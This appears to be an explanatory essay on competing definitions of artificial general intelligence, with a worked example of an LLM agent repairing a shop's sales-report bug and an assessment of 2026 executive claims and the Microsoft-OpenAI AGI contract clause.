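# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether an AI agent that explores a file system meets them

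## The term AGI, and an AI agent exploring a file system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means artificial intelligence with the breadth of human ability. A single AGI system could handle many different kinds of task, whereas most AI programs handle one. Beyond this, researchers, companies and critics each add their own conditions, so a system can be AGI under one definition and fall well short under another. For example, an AI agent might be able to explore an unfamiliar folder of computer files, work out what is wrong there and repair it, but be unable to wash a dish. Whether that agent counts as AGI depends a good deal on who wrote the definition and for what purpose.

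### Narrow and general AI

General AI is usually contrasted with narrow AI. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book that helped popularize the term AGI, Pennachin and Goertzel use "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as playing chess, diagnosing disease, driving a car or proving theorems. Such programs can be extremely good at what they do. Pennachin and Goertzel write that an AGI would direct itself while solving a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains, and that it would have its own thoughts, worries and feelings, which most people now don't require of an AGI.

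The founders of AI research had general intelligence in mind. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Pennachin and Goertzel argue that these were not really general problems, because the program learned nothing from working on them.

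After several such disappointments, most of the field turned to specific problems. Some researchers thought the change made AI more rigorous. But in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2012 volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel objected that the field was accumulating results about narrow domains that nobody could easily combine into one system with general intelligence.

### Where the term came from

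The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would each destabilize a military standoff between equals, because either would let a country build up its arsenal very quickly. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had prepared the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, which was outside the field of AI research.

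Gubrud defined an advanced AGI as a system that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He did not require it to be conscious or to copy the brain's design. He cared about whether it could replace people, because an army that no longer depended on human brains would not have to stop when people got tired.

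AI researchers came up with the same term independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title was too provocative, because narrow AI is also real, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that he did not love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives. Ray Kurzweil's "strong AI" implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

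A community then formed around the name. Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist, organized a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel says the workshop convinced him that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. Others resented the label. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls it a pejorative used to separate researchers doing meaningful work from those supposedly wasting their time on games, although the work on games later helped the whole field.

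Throughout this time, AGI was mainly the name of a research program. In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) "christen" a body of work distinguished by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Five years later, Wang and Goertzel still described AGI as a kind of research and development, and treated its precise definition as one of the questions for the field to work on. Researchers can work without a precise definition, but the lack of one became a problem once companies began to apply the term to particular products, because a claim that AGI has arrived needs a criterion for the product to meet.

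### Whether the early definitions included physical work

Gubrud's examples are organizing a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle. In each case he describes the AI as replacing human brains, so his definition does not require a body. An AI could run a mine by directing machinery, for example. But a pilot must control a moving vehicle in real time, so the definition requires more than desk work.

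Pennachin and Goertzel list five abilities that an AGI should have if it is roughly to match the human kind of general intelligence:

- solving general problems without restriction to one domain, in the sense that a human can;
- most probably, solving problems in particular domains with particular efficiency;
- using its general and its specialized abilities together;
- learning from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers;
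- getting better at novel types of problem as it gains experience with them.

The list doesn't include moving or handling objects. Their remarks on the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass as human in a typed conversation, also suggest that an AGI doesn't need a human-like body. They think it unreasonable to expect a program without such a body to talk convincingly about aging or having the flu, and they conclude that an AGI doesn't have to pass the test.

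Older ambitions for AI were more physical. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." The later "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an Internet connection.

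Her account fits how the field has gradually changed since Minsky. It fits the founding texts on AGI less well, because the 2007 list had no physical requirement. The complaint that AI researchers quietly dropped physical work is therefore fair when applied to the field's older hopes, but weaker when applied to the term AGI.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Much of the confusion comes from two related terms: "human-level AI", which refers to how well a system does its tasks compared with people, and AGI, which in its early sense referred mainly to how many different kinds of task a system can do. Wang and Goertzel call human-level intelligence a critical milestone for AGI research, but their volume also includes a chapter that proposes reaching it through octopus-like abilities, as well as Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of rational behavior, which is not modeled on people. Goertzel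 (2007) disliked the phrase "human level intelligence", and he has more recently called the human level "an arbitrary point".

Superintelligence is far above that point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills, regardless of what it runs on. It therefore combines great breadth with performance that no person reaches.

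In the September 2026 Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in the same article that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Anyone who refuses to call a system AGI until it outdoes the best human experts at everything is in effect using Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

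Breadth also comes in degrees. Goertzel concedes that "general" is an awkward word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Pennachin and Goertzel note that people are uneven too: most estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.

### One run through an unfamiliar folder

The file-exploring agent consists mainly of a model and a harness. The model is a trained network, here a large language model. Training sets its weights, the many numbers that determine its output, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results. Together they form an agent when the model runs in a loop, selecting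 an action, receiving the result and selecting again until the task ends.

The context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, limits what the agent can do. The model keeps nothing from one turn of the loop to the next, so at every turn the harness sends it the record of the job so far, and has to keep that record short enough to fit.

Suppose the owner of a few small shops gives such an agent a folder and says that the third-quarter sales report shows $48,210, but the bank received $45,910. The owner asks why the amounts differ and whether the agent can fix the problem. This example is invented, but the fault is ordinary.

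1. The model receives the complaint and a description of its tools (list, read, search, edit, run), with no information about what is in the folder. It outputs a request to list the contents. The harness runs the listing and adds the result to the record: a guide file named README, a program that loads the orders, a program that builds the report, a program that checks totals, and a file of orders for each month.

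2. The model now receives the listing together with everything before it, and outputs a request to read the guide. The harness returns the text. According to the guide, the tills record refunds as positive amounts with a label beside them, and the loading program is supposed to subtract them. Anyone who changes a program should then run the check, which compares each month with the bank's figures.

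3. With the guide in its context window, the model outputs a request to search every file for "refund", ignoring capital letters. The harness runs the search and returns the first few matching lines from each file, leaving out the rest to save space.

4. The matches come from the guide, which the model has already read, from the loading program and from all three months of orders. The model outputs requests to open two files, the loading program and the September orders. The harness returns the program whole and the top of the long order file. The program subtracts a row only if its label is exactly "refund". In July and August the label has that form, but in September it is "Refund", with a capital.

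5. Having received both files, the model outputs a guess: the program has been adding September's refunds to sales. The guess has a consequence that the agent can test. A refund added when it should be subtracted throws the total off by twice its amount, so September's refunds ought to come to half of the $2,300 gap. The model outputs a short program to add them up, and the harness runs it and returns the answer, $1,150. Orders entered twice could have left the same gap, but only by coincidence would the refunds then come to exactly half of it.

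6. The model receives that figure and outputs a corrected line for the loading program, one that ignores capitals. The harness writes the change to the disk, perhaps after asking the owner's permission. Relabeling the September rows would also have fixed this report, and the same fault would have come back in the next one.

7. On receiving confirmation of the edit, the model outputs a request to rebuild the report and run the check. The harness runs both programs and returns their results: all three months match the bank, and the total is $45,910.

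8. The model receives the clean result and outputs a short note on the cause and the repair, with a request to save it in the folder. The harness saves it. On the next turn the model outputs an answer to the owner with no tool request in it, and the harness ends the loop.

After the job, the folder holds a corrected program, a new report and a note, but the model's weights have not changed. If the report goes wrong again in December, the same model will start from the same weights, and it will benefit from the earlier job only if the harness puts the note, or some other record, into its context window. Whether such notes count as memory is a separate dispute.

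### Why the run looks general, and why it may not be

No programmer wrote a rule to search for refunds when a total comes out too high. The agent based each request on the complaint and the results so far. The same loop, with the same weights, could look for contradictory clauses in a folder of contracts or sort out ten years of badly named photographs. The General Problem Solver also broke goals into pieces, but it was too rigid to handle more than a few kinds of puzzle.

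Agüera y Arcas argues that this flexibility comes from learning to predict the next word, a single task that takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar to do well. Once a model has that knowledge, the set of things one can ask of it "becomes open-ended". Musser notes the objection that people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. If he is right, an agent that works entirely through text may still have broad ability.

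The case against calling the agent AGI starts with the folder. Everything in it is digital and nearly all of it is text, which is what developers train language models on. Guide files called README are very common in published software, and a comparison that fails because of a capital letter is among the most common programming errors. This folder was new to the agent, but its model had very probably been trained on thousands like it.

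Pennachin and Goertzel discuss two definitions of intelligence that bear on whether exploring a file system takes general intelligence. A textbook calls a machine intelligent if, after training within some context, it acts correctly on new data from the same context. Pennachin and Goertzel grant that narrow programs can do this, and say that it is not general intelligence. A book on robotics defines intelligence as "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions." An unfamiliar folder could count as new data in an old context or as an unpredictable condition. It is less predictable than chess, which has a handful of pieces and fixed rules, because a folder can contain anything that people write down. But most folders are alike, because people organize them out of habit. Pennachin and Goertzel also admit that unpredictability is relative, since our surroundings might seem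 as predictable as a chessboard to a creature used to living inside stars.

One good run cannot settle this. Mitchell similarly objects to giving AI systems exams designed for people, because these exams don't distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. The arithmetic in the fifth step is some evidence of flexibility, because the model's training data did not contain this shop's refunds. But the model may well have learned this way of checking a guess in training, and only folders that break the usual conventions would show how widely it can apply the method.

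Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, raises a different objection, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole Internet first. It would reason better than we do after reading far less. Bach's objection concerns how a system acquired its ability, whereas Pennachin and Goertzel hold that intelligence is about "what, not how". They use a separate term, "efficient intelligence", for achieving intelligence with severely limited resources. By their standard, the agent's enormous amount of reading counts against its efficiency but does not settle whether it is general.

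### Five choices in every definition

Much of this disagreement comes down to five choices. Every definition of AGI makes them, sometimes just by leaving a point out.

Definitions of AGI differ first on which tasks count. Gubrud had industry and war in mind, while Pennachin and Goertzel did not want to restrict the term to any domain. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023 but, as Scientific American pointed out, did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must manage before it stops being narrow.

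The agent's rating also depends on which people it is compared with. Most adults could not read the loading program, whereas a working programmer would probably find the fault within a few hours. The same repair therefore puts the agent well ahead of the general public and roughly level with a competent professional.

Reliability, or how often a system succeeds on repeated tasks of the same kind, is easy to overlook in a demonstration, because one mended report does not establish a success rate. Wang and Goertzel ask for problem-solving that is "not necessarily" correct or optimal every time, which is reasonable, since people make mistakes too. But a shop owner who has to recheck every total will want a higher success rate, and if a definition does not specify one, each side can choose its own.

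Definitions also differ on whether a system must learn. Pennachin and Goertzel want a system that builds on its experience and gets better at novel problems. This is usually called continual learning, which means gaining lasting skills or knowledge after training. The model did not change while it repaired the report, so an agent of this kind would struggle to meet any definition that requires the model itself to learn on the job. A definition based only on finished work does not require such learning.

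The last criterion is embodied competence, which is skill at physical tasks carried out through a body or a robot in ordinary surroundings. Minsky's machine had to be able to grease a car, and by that standard an agent that cannot wash a dish does not qualify, however well it handles files. Pennachin and Goertzel's list would not disqualify an agent for being unable to wash dishes.

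## Finding out what a claim of AGI asserts

During 2026 several executives of AI companies announced that AGI had arrived, was close or had stopped being a useful idea. Their statements look like conflicting reports on a single fact, but most of them concern different systems and rely on different definitions. Before weighing any evidence, a judge has to find out what the speaker is claiming, and can start with four questions:

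1. Which system does the speaker mean? It may be a model alone or an agent built on one, and the two can differ a great deal in what they do.
2. By what definition is it AGI? The speaker should at least say which tasks count, which people the system has to match and how often it has to succeed.
3. What is the evidence? It might be a test score, a video demonstration, an anecdote or a personal impression. Other people can usually repeat a test, but they can't repeat an impression.
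4. What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim? Having an interest doesn't make anyone wrong, but it is a good reason to look for a check by someone who doesn't share it.

### Jensen Huang's two announcements

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI and many other companies use to train their models. In March 2026 he was a guest on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman first credited Huang with saying that any timeline for AGI depends on how one defines it. Fridman then offered a definition he called perhaps ridiculous: an AI system that can do Huang's job, by which he meant starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked whether that was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

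Huang's claim was about OpenClaw agents, which can run on models from several companies (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'*). He weakened the definition when he explained the claim. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he told Fridman. He imagined an agent making a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each before the business closed. Such an app would take in more than a billion dollars. But Fridman had asked for a system that could do Huang's job, and Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", so his answer was no by that part of the definition.

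Huang didn't point to any company that an agent had built. He called the app "not out of the question" and compared it to the websites of the early Internet era, most of which were no more sophisticated than what an agent can make today. Even a real case would be weaker evidence of the agent's capability than it seems. Huang admitted that he could not have predicted which of those early companies would succeed, and he said many people in China were sending their agents out to earn money. If enough people do that, one agent may build a successful app by luck without being more capable than the others.

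Kahn adds that Fridman's definition is narrower than most, because building a successful business may not take the whole range of human mental skills. Later in the same interview, Huang described intelligence differently, as a loop of perceiving, understanding, reasoning and planning. This description is closer to what researchers try to measure, but he did not connect it to his claim about AGI.

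In September Huang announced on X that "AGI has arrived". This time he meant GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3. According to the Free Press Journal, he cited the rapid progress of OpenAI's models over four years, credited the Nvidia processors used in training, and said another 400,000 would come online. Rapid progress does not define AGI, since a system can improve quickly and still fall short of it. It is also hard to see how AGI could arrive in September if it had already been achieved in March, unless Huang had changed what he meant by the term. 720 The Voice, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026), noted that OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was AGI.

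Huang has a financial interest here, because Nvidia can expect to sell more chips if people believe that training on huge numbers of them leads to AGI.

### Greg Brockman before and after GPT-6 Astra

In the spring of 2026, Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, told an interviewer, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there." R&D World took this as an estimate of how close AGI was, but he could equally have meant that he was 70 to 80 percent persuaded that existing systems already qualified. On the first reading, it isn't clear what the percentage is a percentage of.

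Brockman also gave a more useful description of AGI. He expected it within a couple of years and thought it would still be "jagged", meaning very strong at some things and very weak at others. But it would have a minimum level of ability, enough to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This comes close to a usable definition. It covers tasks such as repairing a folder of sales programs but not washing dishes, and it allows for unevenness as long as the weakest results are good enough. It still needs a pass mark and a group of people to compare the AI with. Brockman also admitted that AI struggled with some very basic tasks, so the systems of that spring had apparently not reached the minimum.

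R&D World set his remarks beside those of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, who holds that these systems "do stupid things all the time", especially on material unlike what they were trained on. Marcus was speaking in October 2025 about older models, but his point still matters for a definition based on a floor, because testers can't find the floor from impressive results and have to look for the worst ones.

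At the press briefing for Astra, Brockman went further, but news reports differ on how far. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that he told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

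These reports can all be accurate. Together, they describe one executive's belief, which his company did not formally adopt. He also hedged it heavily, saying, "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Nobody could refute that statement, because it is about what a person may reasonably feel.

His other remarks on timing are about opinion too. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". A survey could check that, but it would measure people's opinions of the models rather than the models' capabilities. Gizmodo quotes his prediction that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to "about this time".

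Brockman had several definitions of AGI to choose from. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while The Next Web gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. At the briefing, Brockman connected the "AGI era" with computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person would. He also spoke to Stratechery about a system that can learn from its user, and treated whether it learns through its weights or through written notes as a detail.

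OpenAI offered evidence of what Astra can do. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) describes a video of someone directing a computer by voice, which looked seamless but was staged. It also lists benchmark results, including scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 that varied a good deal with the harness. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch, a significant gap because the company's charter defines AGI in terms of such work. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to make the launch sound historic, since it was about to offer Astra to paying customers.

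### Human-level coding and "figuring things out"

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made a more modest claim in January. She told CNBC that AGI was "such a funny term". She said it had once been useful for asking when AI would be as capable as a human, and that "by some definitions of that, we've already surpassed that." *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that her clearest example was coding, citing Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a critical study from Salford Business School, she compared Claude's coding to that of the company's best engineers.

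Amodei was talking about how well Claude performs in one field. Fletcher and Khan regard human parity in coding as evidence of a specialized skill under well-defined conditions, and they point out that nobody calls Google's search engine or Excel AGI. This slightly understates what coding can do, because an agent that can write and run its own programs can use them for many other jobs, as the agent did when it added up the shop's refunds. But only tests of those other jobs would show how far the skill reaches.

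Outsiders would also find Amodei's comparison hard to repeat, because they don't have access to Anthropic's engineers or their work. She may have had a financial reason to make it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, reported that same month that Anthropic was planning to raise $10 billion, and investors presumably like to hear that Claude codes as well as top engineers. But she was also playing down the term AGI, which makes it less likely that she was trying to profit from the term.

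Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, was much less cautious. In an essay on the prospects for agents in 2026, it declares that "AGI is here, now" and defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out." According to Sequoia, this takes knowledge, which a model gets from its initial training; reasoning, for which the model does extra computation before it answers; and iteration, in which an agent works toward an answer over many steps. Sequoia names coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, as the first systems to have all three.

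But its main example is about hiring. A startup founder asks an agent to find someone who can win over software developers, with enough technical skill to earn the respect of senior engineers and a real liking for Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn and finds hundreds of people with suitable job titles, but can't tell who is good. It then searches YouTube, finds more than 50 conference speakers and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. About a dozen of these also have a real following on Twitter. The agent looks for those who have been posting less recently, reasoning that they may be losing interest in their jobs. Of the three who remain, one has just started a new job and another runs a newly funded company. The agent drafts an email to the third, 31 minutes after it began.

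This story illustrates well what Sequoia means by figuring things out, but it is weak evidence that the agent succeeded. It stops before the candidate replies, so it is unclear whether she wanted to move or would have been good at the job. The guess that quiet people are unhappy at work also goes unchecked. By contrast, when the file-exploring agent guessed that the program was adding refunds to sales, it could check its guess against the size of the gap and the bank's figures.

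The file-exploring agent clearly meets Sequoia's definition. It knew how such programs usually work, reasoned about the refunds, and continued until the totals matched. But a rat that learns its way through a maze has also figured something out, and the definition does not specify how many kinds of thing a system must figure out, how well or how often. Sequoia concedes that the definition is imprecise and won't settle any philosophical debates, and that agents still invent facts, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach.

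Sequoia writes "We are investors" near the start of its essay, which urges founders to build companies around agents. Sequoia makes money when startups grow, so it has good reason to want a definition of AGI that encourages founders to build now.

### When AGI was a term in a contract

For almost seven years, the meaning of AGI affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed.

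Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In July of that year, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal would not cover anything that counted as AGI. According to Kahn, reports at the time said that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when AGI had been achieved. OpenAI's charter defined AGI, but too loosely to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

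OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would invest a further $10 billion, contained a much more concrete definition. The agreement was confidential, but The Information reported the definition in December 2024. According to that report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

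A profit threshold suits a contract because money is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a strange definition of AGI because it ignores breadth. A program that only designed very lucrative drugs could pass, while a system that could do everything a person can would fail if OpenAI couldn't make enough money from it. The threshold is also less exact than it looks. The reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, so somebody would have had to judge what a system could earn in the future. Fletcher and Khan also ask what it means for an AI to "generate" a profit, given how much else goes into selling a product. Still, OpenAI was clearly a long way from the threshold. Kahn reports that it took in about $13 billion in revenue in 2025, burned through $8 billion in cash and didn't expect to break even until 2030.

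In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition and the procedure remained the same.

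Two months later they abandoned the idea. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a license through 2032, but that the license would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect. Brockman's remark in September about the contract supports that inference.

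The clause gave the two companies opposite interests, because OpenAI could have freed itself from Microsoft's claims by declaring AGI. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold can reward delay, vagueness about what a system can do, and gradual changes in the definition, even while the technology stays the same. Other people also stood to gain from the clause. In legal filings against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two related models were already a form of AGI, which would have put them outside Microsoft's license.

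But opposite interests also meant that someone with money at stake would check any declaration. After April, OpenAI's president could talk about an AGI era without setting off a review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already written in January 2025, while the clause was in force, that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI", so the president had not necessarily been waiting for this change. However, Altman's claim was about a plan, and it committed OpenAI to nothing under the contract.

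### Whether AGI is now a marketing term

Siegler wrote of the Astra launch that AGI has become "a marketing term" and that Brockman had treated it as one. Kahn reports a similar complaint, that companies like the term because it is ill-defined, which makes it easy to claim great strides toward AGI. Fletcher and Khan go further and call the companies' definitions "political instruments". In their view, each definition draws attention to certain capabilities, makes the company's business model look legitimate and influences what proof investors or regulators can demand.

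Microsoft's conduct in 2023 is some of the better evidence that a claim of AGI can mean different things in different contexts. That March, its researchers published a paper describing GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI, and many critics accused them of hype. The same year, Microsoft agreed to a contract that reportedly defined AGI as AI that could generate about $100 billion in profits. GPT-4 was nowhere near that, so Microsoft's standard for its own rights was far stricter than its standard for publicity.

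The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has offered a more innocent explanation for the confusion, which is that a vague destination becomes harder to define as one gets nearer to it. A driver 500 kilometers from the Alps can head for "the mountains", but once the car is in the foothills, the passengers may honestly disagree about whether they have arrived. Similarly, when no program could both correct a sales report and compare two contracts, researchers had little need to decide whether an AGI must also learn on the job or load a dishwasher.

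Irving's explanation fits the history of the term well. The field's founders left the precise definition open long before there was anything to sell, and researchers without a product still disagree about it. His explanation accounts less well for why Huang gave up half of Fridman's definition within a single answer. The two explanations are compatible, because a word can become vague without anyone intending it and still help sell things. One way to tell which explanation applies to a particular claim is to ask the speaker what result would make them withdraw it. Someone who is honestly unsure where the boundary lies can usually suggest one, such as a failure rate above one in ten on ordinary office tasks, while someone who mainly wants a headline has little reason to.

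By November 2026 some executives had moved on to a stronger term, superintelligence. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. Two days later Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived, and added "Welcome to the singularity." El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* points out that his post named no system and gave no specific evidence, although he had credited the proof to superintelligence the day before. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions.

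On the same day, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving." Wang leads a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. But *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (Anews, 2026) also reports his warning that people might not keep control of AI that improves itself without limits, and that warning does little to promote his business. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to extend to practically every field, however, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if mathematicians confirm it, would be an extraordinary result in one of them.

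### Which claims someone could test

Some of these claims could be tested more or less as they stand, while others first need a definition or a pass mark.

| Claim | A possible test | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, March: an agent could briefly build a billion-dollar business | Look for a business of that value that an agent started and ran | How much human help is allowed, and by what date it should happen |
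| Huang, September: "AGI has arrived" | None as stated | The definition |
| Brockman, spring: AI will soon do almost any intellectual task on a computer | Draw such tasks at random and look for the worst results | The pass mark, and the people to compare with |
| Brockman, September: "the AGI era" | None as stated | What would show that the era had not begun |
| Amodei: Claude has reached human level in coding | Give Claude and engineers the same work, and have graders mark it without knowing whose it is | Which engineers, and which kinds of work |
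| Sequoia: agents can figure things out | Any single success is enough | What would count as failure |
| The reported 2023 contract: systems able to earn about $100 billion | Examine OpenAI's accounts and forecasts | Who judges what a system could earn |

Sequoia also made a forecast that is easier to test than its definition. METR, a research organization, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take to do them. Sequoia assumed that this length doubles about every seven months, and concluded that agents should reliably complete a full day of expert work by 2028 and a full year of it by 2034. To test the forecast, people would only have to agree on what success rate counts as reliable.

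The claims about coding and profit are among the easiest to test, but they are narrow. Brockman's floor is the only claim in the table that is both broad and reasonably definite, and testing it properly would require a very large sample of the tasks people do on computers.

A company selling the file-exploring agent would face the same difficulty. If it announced that the agent is AGI, a judge could ask for a more exact claim, such as that the agent, with a particular model and harness, will find and repair the fault without help in at least 90 of 100 folders that neither it nor its developers have seen. The claim could add that the agent will do at least as well as working programmers who get a day for each folder. Anyone with 100 broken folders and a few programmers could test this. If the agent passed, the company would have shown that the agent is very good at repairing folders, but would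 still have to explain why that counts as the breadth of human ability.

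## Testing the agent against paid human work

Several definitions of AGI use paid work as the standard, so a judge can look at what a system gets done without first settling what intelligence is. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Sam Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI. But the charter is still the obvious place to look for what Brockman's "AGI era" might mean.

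Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" instead. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give two versions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The first requires machines to outperform humans at every task, while the second requires a system to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine that does not outperform humans at even one task fails the first version but may still meet the second.

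Other forecasters ask whether AI could replace remote workers. One definition requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues equate this with being able to automate almost all remote cognitive work. Physical jobs no longer count, but the system has to compete with top experts rather than typical workers.

Such differences greatly affect forecasts. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. They add that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years.

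### What the charter leaves open

Sarma and colleagues point out that the charter doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means. One could count tasks, hours or wages. Tasks are the hardest to count because they have no natural size. Closing a shop's monthly accounts could be one task or 40. Hours are easier, but counting them gives an hour of surgery the same weight as an hour of filing. Counting wages gives the surgery more weight, but the result then depends on what people happen to earn.

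"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. An agent could easily beat the average adult at drawing a floor plan and still produce one that no architect would accept. The phrase also leaves unclear whether speed and price count. If an agent's report is slightly worse than a professional's but costs a hundredth as much, many customers would prefer the agent's.

The charter doesn't say how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system can need. The shop owner in the running example described the problem and might also have approved the change to the loading program, but most people would still call the agent's work autonomous. If the owner had to reread every file to make sure the agent was right, the agent would be more like an assistant.

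### How much work people can do from home

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman estimated how many US jobs people could do entirely from home (*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, 2020). They used surveys of workers in almost 1,000 occupations and ruled out an occupation if it met any one of 15 conditions, for example if its workers spent most of their time walking or running, or if handling and moving objects was very important. The remaining occupations made up 37 percent of US jobs and 46 percent of wages.

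An agent that could do all of those jobs better than the people who hold them would be far more capable than the file-exploring agent, but whether it could do "most" work would still depend on how one counts the work.

| Work that counts | Share of jobs the agent could do | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| All US jobs | 37% | 46% |
| All US jobs, but dealing with the public no longer rules a job out | about 46% | about 52% |
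| Only jobs that people can do entirely from home | 100% | 100% |

If physical jobs count, this remarkable agent falls short of half by either measure. If they don't, it passes easily.

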